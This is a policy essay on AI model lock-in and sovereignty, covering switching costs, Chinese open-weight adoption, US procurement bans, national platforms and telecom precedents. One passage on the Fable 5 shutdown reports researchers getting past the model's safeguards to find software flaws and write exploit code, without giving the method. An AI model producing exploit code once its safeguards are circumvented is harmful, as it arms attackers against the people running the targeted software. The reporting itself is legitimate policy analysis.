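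### What an adopter can take to another model

A company that adopts an open-weight model soon writes prompts for it, builds tests to check its answers and connects it to other software. The company may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. It can move most of this to a different base model, though some of it needs reworking.

| What the company has | What happens when it changes base model |
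|---|---|
| The old weights | It keeps them and can use them during the move |
| Training examples and tests | It can use nearly all of them again |
| Prompts | It must retest them and reword some, because models respond differently to the same instructions |
| Fine-tuned weights | It must train again, because the adjustments fit only the old model's parameters |
| Serving software and tools | It changes little if both models run in common software |
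| Staff skills | Most still apply, but knowledge of the old model's quirks does not |
| Reliance on the publisher's next release | It must rely on a different publisher |

The serving software is often the easiest part to change. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 gives a one-line command for starting the model in vLLM, which also runs most competing models. Applications send requests in a format compatible with OpenAI's, so a programmer can switch an application to another model by changing a name and an address, although getting equally good answers from that model takes longer.

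Fine-tuning usually costs the most to repeat. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor's computing bill would have been about a third higher if it had trained an equivalent base itself. Switching to another free base would avoid that cost, but Cursor would have to repeat much of its own training.

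It would have to retrain for a new version of Kimi as well. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a model of this kind: $2 million on training examples and tests, $7 million on computing power, and $1 million on prompts and integration. Moving to the same publisher's next version means spending the $7 million on computing power again. Moving to a competitor's base model costs the same $7 million, plus perhaps $500,000 to rework the prompts. Switching publishers at upgrade time therefore adds only about $500,000. If a ban forces the company to switch just after it has finished training, it has to spend the full $7.5 million sooner than it would have for a normal upgrade.

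Some companies make it easier to replace a model by using several at once. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, sends its simpler code reviews to Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. This requires tests that compare models on DoorDash's own work, and the same tests would help it choose a replacement for Kimi.

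The need for newer models is harder to escape. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that countries come to depend on future releases because the models they already have soon become outdated. She considers this dependence shallow for now because a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. It would deepen if fine-tuned models, tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese models faster than users could switch. One sign would be if developers in Southeast Asia stopped using both American and Chinese base models for their regional models.

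Fine-tuned models seem the least likely of the things Sharma lists to lock users in for long, because their owners have to remake them at every upgrade anyway. Tools and engineers' habits last longer, especially when they are also suited to particular chips. DeepSeek's work with Huawei could create that kind of dependence on Huawei's chips, though Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days.

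### Do the usage figures show lock-in?

Chinese open-weight models have become very popular. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face and was still the most downloaded open-weight family in the world in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. By March 2026 it also had the most derivatives on Hugging Face, over 100,000 (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*).

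Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model. A server that fetches the files every night adds 365 downloads in a year, while a company that fetches them once and copies them to a thousand machines adds one. Download counts also don't show whether anyone still uses the model a month later. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so the number of derivatives is slightly better evidence of commitment, but it includes compressed copies and abandoned experiments and leaves out private models such as Composer 2.

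Luong sees a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. This is the increasing-returns argument from Arthur's model, and it is plausible, since every outside developer who finds a fault in Qwen or publishes a better way to fine-tune it also helps Alibaba. But Llama had the same advantage until 2025, as the most popular base model with the most tutorials and derivatives, and it still lost its lead to Qwen about two years after Llama 2 came out. If this advantage had been strong enough to lock users in, Llama's lead should have grown.

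OpenRouter's figures measure use rather than downloads. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens Americans requested through the service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

These figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines, which is why the two House committees that investigated Chinese models warned that data from such services could "drastically understate" how much those models are used. But the figures also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could instead overstate the Chinese share. Counting tokens also gives cheap models as much weight as expensive ones. If 60 per cent of tokens went to Chinese models and the rest to American models costing 30 times as much, the largest price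 gap the committees found, the Chinese models would account for just under 5 per cent of spending.

Spending data suggest more modest adoption. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, found that 6.1 per cent of its customers with AI spending paid for model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight models, including Chinese ones, in July 2026. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. Ramp's count misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

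Testing for lock-in requires following the same users over time, as OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z did in a December 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens. Most models lost most of their early users quickly, but a few groups of users stayed much longer. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, its launch month, were still using it five months later. OpenRouter and a16z suggest that these users had found the first model able to do their particular job and saw little reason to look further. Some DeepSeek users left, tried other models and came back.

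Even in that unusually loyal group, more than half left within five months. Those who stayed may simply have liked the model, since OpenRouter makes switching very easy. The study would miss the companies most likely to be stuck, those that have spent months fine-tuning a model on their own servers.

The figures show popularity but little lock-in. The strongest evidence against lock-in is the fast turnover from Llama to Qwen, although it shows only that new projects moved. Companies that fine-tuned Llama in 2024 may still be running it, and nobody counts them. The turnover also partly supports Sharma's argument, because users moved to the developer whose new releases they preferred.

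### The House committees' warning

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had begun their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*), and they wrote to DoorDash in July. The companies supplied documents and answered questions in person.

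Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. DoorDash has approved and uses several Chinese model families. All three companies said they chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb also told the committees that it could adapt open-weight models far more freely than closed ones.

In a July letter to DoorDash, the committees had acknowledged another reason for using Chinese models, which is that companies might want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). A company that adds Qwen to a service built on OpenAI's models becomes less dependent on OpenAI, at least while it keeps both working.

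The committees' main claim about dependence is that China gives models away as a strategy. They note that the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds and subsidised computing power help the developers bear heavy losses. The committees interpret the new licence terms as the start of a phase in which users will have to pay.

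This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want foreign users to depend on Chinese AI, but weaker evidence of why each company publishes its weights. Moonshot did so after its closed model failed to attract users. Alibaba's free models bring customers to its cloud business, a benefit an American company might also seek. The government's proposed export controls are also hard to reconcile with a plan to spread Chinese models as widely as possible, unless Beijing believes that enough users already depend on them. Even if the strategy is deliberate, it may fail.

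The committees also warn that replacing a Chinese model "can take months of work". That seems reasonable for a model like Composer 2, whose owner has to train and test again. But the committees open their report by comparing Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which they say took years to remove. Their claim that derivatives are hard to trace is more convincing. A company can't begin to replace a Chinese model until it knows that one of its suppliers is using it.

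Cursor has told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It is in a good position to do so because SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, and Cursor has helped to train them. Other companies would need to find a replacement elsewhere, and the committees say that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

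Uren agrees about the shortage and calls for the government to support American open-weight models, as the report recommends. He is less convinced by the report's security warnings. The committees say ordinary tests may miss the risks of Chinese models, but this could be true of any AI system, and DoorDash already treats all its models' output as untrusted. The committees' price comparison also leaves out the cost of running a model on one's own machines.

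Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in the summer of 2026 warning against broad limits on open models. The signatories include large users of such models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that without open weights, the many countries that cannot train large models would have to send their data to foreign companies. He also expects restrictions to drive use into places where nobody can monitor it. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

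Gomes's objection applies much more to a general ban than to what the committees propose, under which Airbnb could keep using Qwen. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists bans on the models in federal systems and contract work, their removal from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and limits on what federal cybersecurity grants can buy.

### Removal through government purchasing

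Washington's actual attempts to remove Chinese models have been narrower still. In December 2025 the annual defence law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed a similar order for civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department, which it published in October. According to the financial blog ZeroHedge (2026), agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, as well as other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, and may not buy them again. Suppliers therefore have to know whether DeepSeek's models were used to develop their software. The department gave security reasons, including the risk that users' data would reach China, but did not publish its evidence.

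The October order covered only DeepSeek. In September, Reuters had found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to extend the Pentagon's ban to ten other Chinese companies and models derived from theirs, which would close part of that gap for the military.

These measures rely on the government's power as a customer. It can decide what runs on its own computers and put conditions in its contracts without claiming authority over what private citizens download. A wider ban might not survive in court. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading weights could count as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some of the laws the government would use. A ban would also raise free speech questions and be hard to enforce, since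 the weights are already on private computers across the country.

Purchasing rules can still affect private customers. Suppose a software company saves $1 million a year by using DeepSeek and earns $3 million a year from federal contracts. Keeping a separate version without DeepSeek for federal customers would cost it $2 million a year. Its cheapest choice is to drop DeepSeek for everyone and lose the $1 million saving. A company with no government business would not have this reason to drop it.

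Moonshot's new licence could give Washington another way to restrict the company's models. Under the old terms, an American cloud company could download Kimi and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. A large company that wants to sell access to K3 now needs a contract with Moonshot, and the Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make the contract illegal. Interconnected concludes that revenue has made the company easier to regulate. Blocking or outlawing these contracts would remove K3 from large American clouds, but companies that already had the weights could probably keep using them internally.

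In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were discussing a milder measure. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Unlike the removal orders, the requirement would apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. Airbnb could comply quickly because it knows it uses Qwen. A company that buys its customer-service software would first have to ask its supplier which model the software uses, and the supplier might have to ask someone else.

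## What do national AI platforms lock in?

The effect of a supply cut-off on a national AI platform depends on what the country gets from abroad. Singapore downloads foreign models and adapts them. Switzerland trained its own model, but on American chips. Many governments pay to use a closed model on an American company's servers, and a few are considering complete packages from one supplier.

| What the country takes from abroad | What a cut-off stops at once | What decays | What continues |
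|---|---|---|---|
| A complete package | Cloud services, closed models and technical support | Chips the country owns, and software that no longer gets updates | Buildings, power supply and local copies of data |
| A base model to adapt | Nothing already running | The adapted model, as competitors get better ones | The weights, local training data and tests |
| Chips to train its own model | Deliveries of new chips | The chips, and with them the ability to train a competitive successor | The model, the training code and the team's skills |
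| Access to a closed model | Every application that uses the model | Prompts and staff habits that suited it | The user's own data and tests, which work with other models |

The American export packages approved in November 2026 still need buyers, so the closest example of a complete imported package is the planned American-run campus in Abu Dhabi. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* lists hardware, models, applications and compliance standards among what the United Arab Emirates would get from that deal. But the country also uses Chinese technology. Its state-funded AI university, MBZUAI, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, trained it on chips from the American company Cerebras and runs it in data centres owned by the Emirati company G42. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could take the finished model away. G42 had to sell its Chinese holdings to get American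 chips, but publicly funded bodies such as MBZUAI kept working with Chinese partners.

### How Singapore changed base models

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of models from the government-backed programme AI Singapore. The team trained the first version from scratch in 2023, with up to 7 billion parameters. It built the second on Meta's Llama 3, then added Google's Gemma 2 as a base model for the third and Alibaba's Qwen3 for the fourth.

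Singapore never relied on Alibaba alone, although TechNode (2025) reported the fourth version of SEA-LION as a move from Meta to Alibaba. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced in May that version 4.5 used both Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and Google's Gemma 4. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* also lists Switzerland's Apertus among the base models. On the official programme page, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes building on whichever open models are best as the normal method.

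AI Singapore can switch base models easily because it adds fairly little to them. According to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* page, the team made that model only by merging models and by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The team used its own tests and its own collection of instructions in Southeast Asian languages, and both would work with another base model.

The tie to Alibaba goes further than the base model. SEA-LION was also trained to imitate a larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters. For the fourth version, Alibaba Cloud provided technical support and 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. If Singapore dropped Qwen, it would need another model for SEA-LION to imitate and might lose Alibaba's help. It could still switch within one release cycle if another developer kept publishing good models. China's proposed licensing of weights and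 Meta's retreat from large open releases make that less certain.

Two smaller projects follow the same method. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes AfriqueQwen-14B, which researchers at McGill University in Montreal made by training Qwen further on 20 African languages. It is free to download, but no African government runs it as a national platform. A ministry that adopted it would need Alibaba for the next base model and the Montreal group, or a similar one, for the next African version.

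### Malaysia's retracted plan

In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI platform that would run models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, on chips from another, Huawei. She said 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend units would be in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. The trade ministry described the project as a private company's venture.

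About a week earlier, Washington had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might break its export rules. Malaysia's data centres needed more Nvidia chips than Huawei could replace with its own, so the government had much to lose by ignoring the warning. Malaysian companies can still run DeepSeek's models on Nvidia chips, so the pressure kept out Chinese hardware but not Chinese models.

### What counts as training from scratch?

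South Korea set out to develop models that were not built on foreign ones. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, to compete for subsidised chips and data. Each had to train its model from scratch, which normally means starting from random weights instead of another developer's.

Around the end of the year, critics accused three of the teams of breaking the rule. The head of another Korean AI company said some parameters in Upstage's model looked like those of a model from China's Zhipu. He apologised after Upstage showed its training records in public. Critics also said SK Telecom's code resembled DeepSeek's, a complaint about the model's design rather than its weights. Naver had used the weights of a Qwen component that turns images into numbers, but said the component was a standard part attached to Naver's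 own core.

In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver over the Qwen weights and NC AI over its scores. In February it added a smaller company, Motif Technologies, which brought the number of competitors to four.

The Qwen component gave Beijing no way to switch off Naver's model, but meeting a stricter rule shows that a team can rebuild every part, and rules out faults or licence terms inherited from somebody else's weights. The Korean teams still trained on Nvidia chips, and losing access to those would stop them from building a competitive successor. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, a piece of investor research, says South Korea and Japan want to make the chips as well, which would address this larger dependence at a much higher price.

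Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to release Apertus, a model trained from scratch, in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and covers more than 1,000 languages. The developers released the weights and training code and documented the data, so another team could repeat or change the work. An American embargo would leave all of this intact, but the universities would have to train the next model on ageing Nvidia chips.

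India is funding several projects. Its IndiaAI Mission, which Sacra puts at $1.1 billion, backs a 105-billion-parameter model that Sarvam AI presented in February 2026. BharatGen, a publicly funded group, is building other models. Sacra describes India's approach as local models on American clouds, although Indian data-centre companies also supply subsidised Nvidia chips. In a cut-off, only the models run by Indian operators would be safe from immediate shutdown.

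| Platform | Chips | Cloud or operator | Base model | Backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 4.5, Singapore | Nvidia in AI Singapore's speed tests | Each user's choice | Qwen 3.6 or Gemma 4 | National Research Foundation |
| K2 Think, United Arab Emirates | Cerebras | G42 | Qwen 2.5 | State-funded university |
| Malaysia's 2025 plan (retracted) | Huawei Ascend | Private company | DeepSeek | Private company |
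| South Korea's contest | Nvidia | Korean companies | None allowed | Science ministry |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Nvidia | National supercomputing centre | None | Federal universities |
| Sarvam 105B, India | Nvidia | Indian operators, American clouds | None | IndiaAI Mission |
| Rio de Janeiro's model | Each user's choice | Each user's choice | Qwen | City government |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | Each user's choice | Each user's choice | Qwen | Montreal researchers |

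### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, governments that rent a closed model saw what a cut-off looks like. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defending software against hackers.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone. Its other models kept working. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call this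 the first time Washington had applied export controls to a model instead of chips.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's testing of its own product is right, the order took away Fable 5 but left foreign users a Chinese model that could do what had caused the alarm.

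On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations. It was still negotiating access for foreign organisations when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Access resumed after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to test them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI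 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so choosing another American supplier would not have removed the risk.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block the model for Americans too and used export law because it was available. An unnamed official told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to delay the release. If this account is right, the order was less of a move against allies, but that should not reassure them much. American customers also lost Fable 5, which gave Washington a reason to settle the matter quickly. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a later order could spare Americans and last much longer abroad. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, which is an early sign of such a split.

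The immediate harm was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) notes that the models were only days old, so it is unlikely any European company had built its business on them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* says companies that had begun using Fable 5 probably went back to earlier models, with some delay. An order covering all of Anthropic's models after two years of customer use would be a far more serious test.

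### What governments and companies did afterwards

The response was mostly statements. On 14 June the European Commission said it was assessing the effects, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the order another illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to New Space Economy (2026). French politicians called for faster support for the French AI company Mistral. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported proposals in India for a fund of $5 billion a year, several times the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

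The clearest purchasing decision came from France, which cited the Anthropic case when it announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Tom's Hardware, which relays this from Reuters, also mentions a French move from WhatsApp to a national messaging service. France therefore reacted to the order by changing suppliers of software other than AI models.

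Some of the changes that people link to the shutdown began before it. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public systems off Microsoft. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act came out earlier in June. The Act is meant to keep other countries from controlling Europe's access to important AI.

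Rival developers responded within days. China's Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro published its model a day later, and Japan's Sakana offered a model it said carried no risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But nobody trains such a model in two days, so the shutdown could have affected only when the first two were released and how they were advertised.

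There is little sign that customers abandoned Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an October analysis for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, describes caution among government contractors but a surge in public use of Claude during the company's disputes with Washington. In September Anthropic was still offering its newest models to the governments of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the loss of trust will be hard to repair. They may be right, since a government with a three-year contract would not show its distrust until the contract ended.

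The shutdown also undercut Washington's sales effort. 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), relaying an Axios report, quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that officials evidently no longer valued the thinking behind the AI export programme. Companies still applied to sell through the programme, but foreign governments' willingness to buy is the better test. The first signed contracts will show how much those governments want a closed American model in the package.

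Better contracts can solve only part of the problem. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension and events outside either party's control. Such clauses can secure a refund, advance notice where the law allows it, or help with moving to another model, but they can't require an American company to disobey an American order.

### Who comes to depend on a platform?

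Domestic factors also make a platform harder to leave once it has a budget, a contract and daily users. For example, Anthropic offered Claude to US federal agencies for $1 a year, and the Department of Health and Human Services gave it to its staff in December 2025. In October 2026, with the discount about to end, the department said it would buy Claude without inviting competing bids, to keep the service running until it held a competition.

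FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who took the award as an admission of dependence. HHS wanted chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, which several companies sell. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a technology to sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later, and that strategy seems to have worked here.

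The same department had shown that it could switch when it had to. Earlier in 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Food and Drug Administration began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini. The Pentagon took longer. It stopped using Claude eight months after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. By May the Pentagon already had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. The court case may explain some of the delay, so eight months is a rough upper estimate for the technical work.

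Training programmes strengthen this kind of tie when the supplier runs them. Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, told government buyers in September that the company wanted to make sure they could use its models. Such training helps the buyers and also gives their staff habits that suit Claude.

Public money in Singapore has created a group of people with a stake in SEA-LION. The S$70 million national programme covers SEA-LION and a second family of models (Tan 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The country's central bank and the Indonesian technology company GoTo have built applications on these models. Computer Weekly describes other local applications and reports that the Qwen version of SEA-LION runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which suits small companies.

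When AI Singapore changes the base model, these users have to choose between retesting their applications and staying on an old version. They depend on AI Singapore more than on Alibaba or Google, because it chooses the base model and does most of the adapting. If the government ended the programme, they would lose the next version and have to adapt a model themselves, so they have good reason to defend the programme's budget.

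Governments can make this worse by not saying how they will judge a programme. In February 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked what measures showed whether the national models were meeting their goals. The digital ministry named users and said local engineers had gained skills, but gave no performance figures (MDDI, 2026). Without such figures, it is hard to argue that the programme should stop or that it deserves more support.

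Rules that favour domestic suppliers also create dependence. A French ministry that must buy from a French company is safe from an order like the one against Fable 5, but it has fewer alternatives if that company raises its prices or falls behind.

### Is AI sovereignty worth paying for?

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define sovereignty as a country's ability to make its own decisions about AI. They treat it as a matter of degree, and it does not require a country to produce everything at home. The report rates countries on layers running from minerals and energy to skilled people. The United States is a leader in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals, and the EU's members are leaders in every layer except computing hardware. China is a leader in all of them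 but still can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies. Since even China needs foreign suppliers, smaller countries are very unlikely to manage without them.

The Brookings report recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies the layers where it is most exposed and diversifies its suppliers there. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC all donate to Brookings, and several would lose business to national platforms. Brookings says donors do not influence its findings, and independent evidence supports the report's main finding.

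Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, reach a similar conclusion from the Fable 5 case. They think most countries can control where a model runs, what data it uses and who may use it. Almost no country can train models that keep up with the leaders, because the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power.

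At those rates, a fixed budget quickly falls behind. Suppose a government can pay for a tenth of a leading training run this year. Three years later, the same money would buy between 1/80 and 1/430 of one. The government's new model may be better than its first, since computing gets cheaper and methods improve, but it will be further behind the best model for sale.

This is the strongest part of the case that most national models waste money. Tanner and colleagues add that governments may duplicate one another's work and produce systems that few people use. Singapore's minister has said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model. If a free foreign model handles Malay or Tamil just as well, users have no reason to choose the national one, so AI Singapore has to keep improving on a base model that is itself getting better.

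Rohozinski takes the opposite view, arguing that a government that rents its AI lets another country set the terms and will probably face higher prices or lose the service. The Fable 5 order is good evidence that access can end. It is weaker evidence that a country needs to train its own model, because any ministry running an open-weight model on its own chips would not have lost service on 12 June.

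Falling back on such a model lowers quality. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test of Kimi K3, at the time the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. A defence ministry might still find the gap unacceptable, but it would hardly matter for translating letters or answering questions about benefits.

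The accusation of waste therefore applies mainly to countries that train a model from scratch, hoping to replace the best closed models. Adapting an existing model costs much less and protects a country from the same sudden loss of access. Switzerland and South Korea can still defend their spending as a way to train engineers and to have a model whose origins they know. These benefits are real, but a government should be able to say how many engineers it has trained and who uses the model.

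## What do telecommunications networks show about late reversal?

National AI platforms are too new to show what leaving one would cost after ten years. Telecommunications networks are old enough, and American officials often cite the removal of Huawei equipment. The House committees' November report compared Chinese AI models to that case. Other cases turned out differently. A split between mobile standards ended as the technology advanced, and an American export rule drove some satellite buyers to European suppliers.

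### How 4G ended the split between GSM and CDMA

In the late 1980s, European governments and phone companies agreed on one digital standard for mobile networks, GSM, and reserved radio frequencies for it. The United States let each company choose. Some chose GSM, while Sprint and the companies that later formed Verizon chose CDMA, which Qualcomm, a Californian company, had developed. GSM phones take turns on a frequency, whereas CDMA phones all transmit at once and the network tells them apart by a code.

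A phone built only for GSM or only for CDMA did not work on the other standard's networks. To change standards, a company therefore had to replace the radios on its masts and get every customer to change phones. Europe's early agreement gave manufacturers a large common market, and by the late 2000s about four-fifths of the world's mobile subscribers used GSM or its successor. But the American approach gave companies a chance to show that CDMA worked, and engineers used the same technique in GSM's 3G successor.

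Verizon left CDMA when 4G arrived. In 2007 it chose LTE, the 4G standard that GSM companies were also adopting, over a successor to CDMA that Qualcomm dropped a year later. The choice gave Verizon access to phones made for a world market. Verizon needed new radios and phones for 4G whichever standard it chose, so changing standards added little to the cost. A buyer whose AI chips are due for replacement is in much the same position.

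The old network took much longer to disappear. Verizon started its LTE service in 2010 but kept CDMA for voice calls and older phones until the end of 2022. In the meantime, it sold phones that worked on both networks.

### How Chinese credit built Ethiopia's network

Huawei and ZTE, China's two large makers of network equipment, sold to poorer countries with the help of loans from Chinese state banks. Sharma cites a Samsung executive who told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the resulting prices.

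In 2006 Ethiopia's state telephone company agreed to buy all its equipment from ZTE for three years. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, describes the financing in *ZTE provides $1.53 billion, CDB-backed supplier's credit for Phases 1-3*. ZTE lent the company $1.53 billion for the purchase, with backing from the state-owned China Development Bank. Dalton reported in the Wall Street Journal that ZTE beat its Western competitors through this financing. The network grew from fewer than 1.2 million mobile subscribers in September 2007 to about 17.5 million in 2012.

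The World Bank later found no evidence of a competitive tender, of a commercial reason for giving one supplier so large a contract, or of effective protection against high prices. It did not find that ZTE had acted improperly. The debt has far outlasted the exclusive contract. Ethiopia was due to finish repaying the loan in 2023 but rescheduled it and will now be paying until June 2028, 21 years after ZTE began installing the equipment.

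Ethiopia ended ZTE's monopoly in 2013 by dividing a $1.6 billion expansion equally between ZTE and Huawei. Both companies lent Ethiopia the money on identical terms, with interest of about 2 per cent at the time. But ZTE then refused to replace an old network in the capital, Addis Ababa, unless it received another $150 million. AidData's *[Cancelled Portion] China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE* reports that Ethiopia cancelled ZTE's contract in April 2014 and approached Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia did not reply, while Ericsson offered to take over four of ZTE's six zones for $550 million. When ZTE heard about these talks, it agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge, and Ethiopia let it keep the other two zones.

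Ericsson's loan was more expensive than ZTE's. Ericsson first asked for 7.5 per cent interest over ten years, compared with ZTE's 2 per cent over 13. On $550 million, the difference is about $30 million in interest in the first year. Ethiopia negotiated better terms, but they were still worse than ZTE's.

Sharma says Ethiopia restored its bargaining power by splitting the work between two Chinese suppliers. AidData's account suggests that this was not enough, because ZTE made its demand after Huawei had joined the project and dropped the demand only when Ericsson was about to replace ZTE. Ethiopia could change suppliers without great technical difficulty, but its main obstacle was that suppliers outside China charged more for credit.

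### The American removal programme

The United States decided to remove Chinese equipment after many small, mostly rural carriers had installed it. Congress created a programme, known as rip and replace, to reimburse them for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and provided $1.9 billion for it in 2020, before the carriers had applied. The *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), from the FCC, the American communications regulator, puts the total of the cost estimates it approved at $4.98 billion. The programme was therefore short of money from the start, although people often mistake the gap between the two figures for a rise in its cost.

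The shortfall led to smaller payments and repeated delays until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from a sale of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

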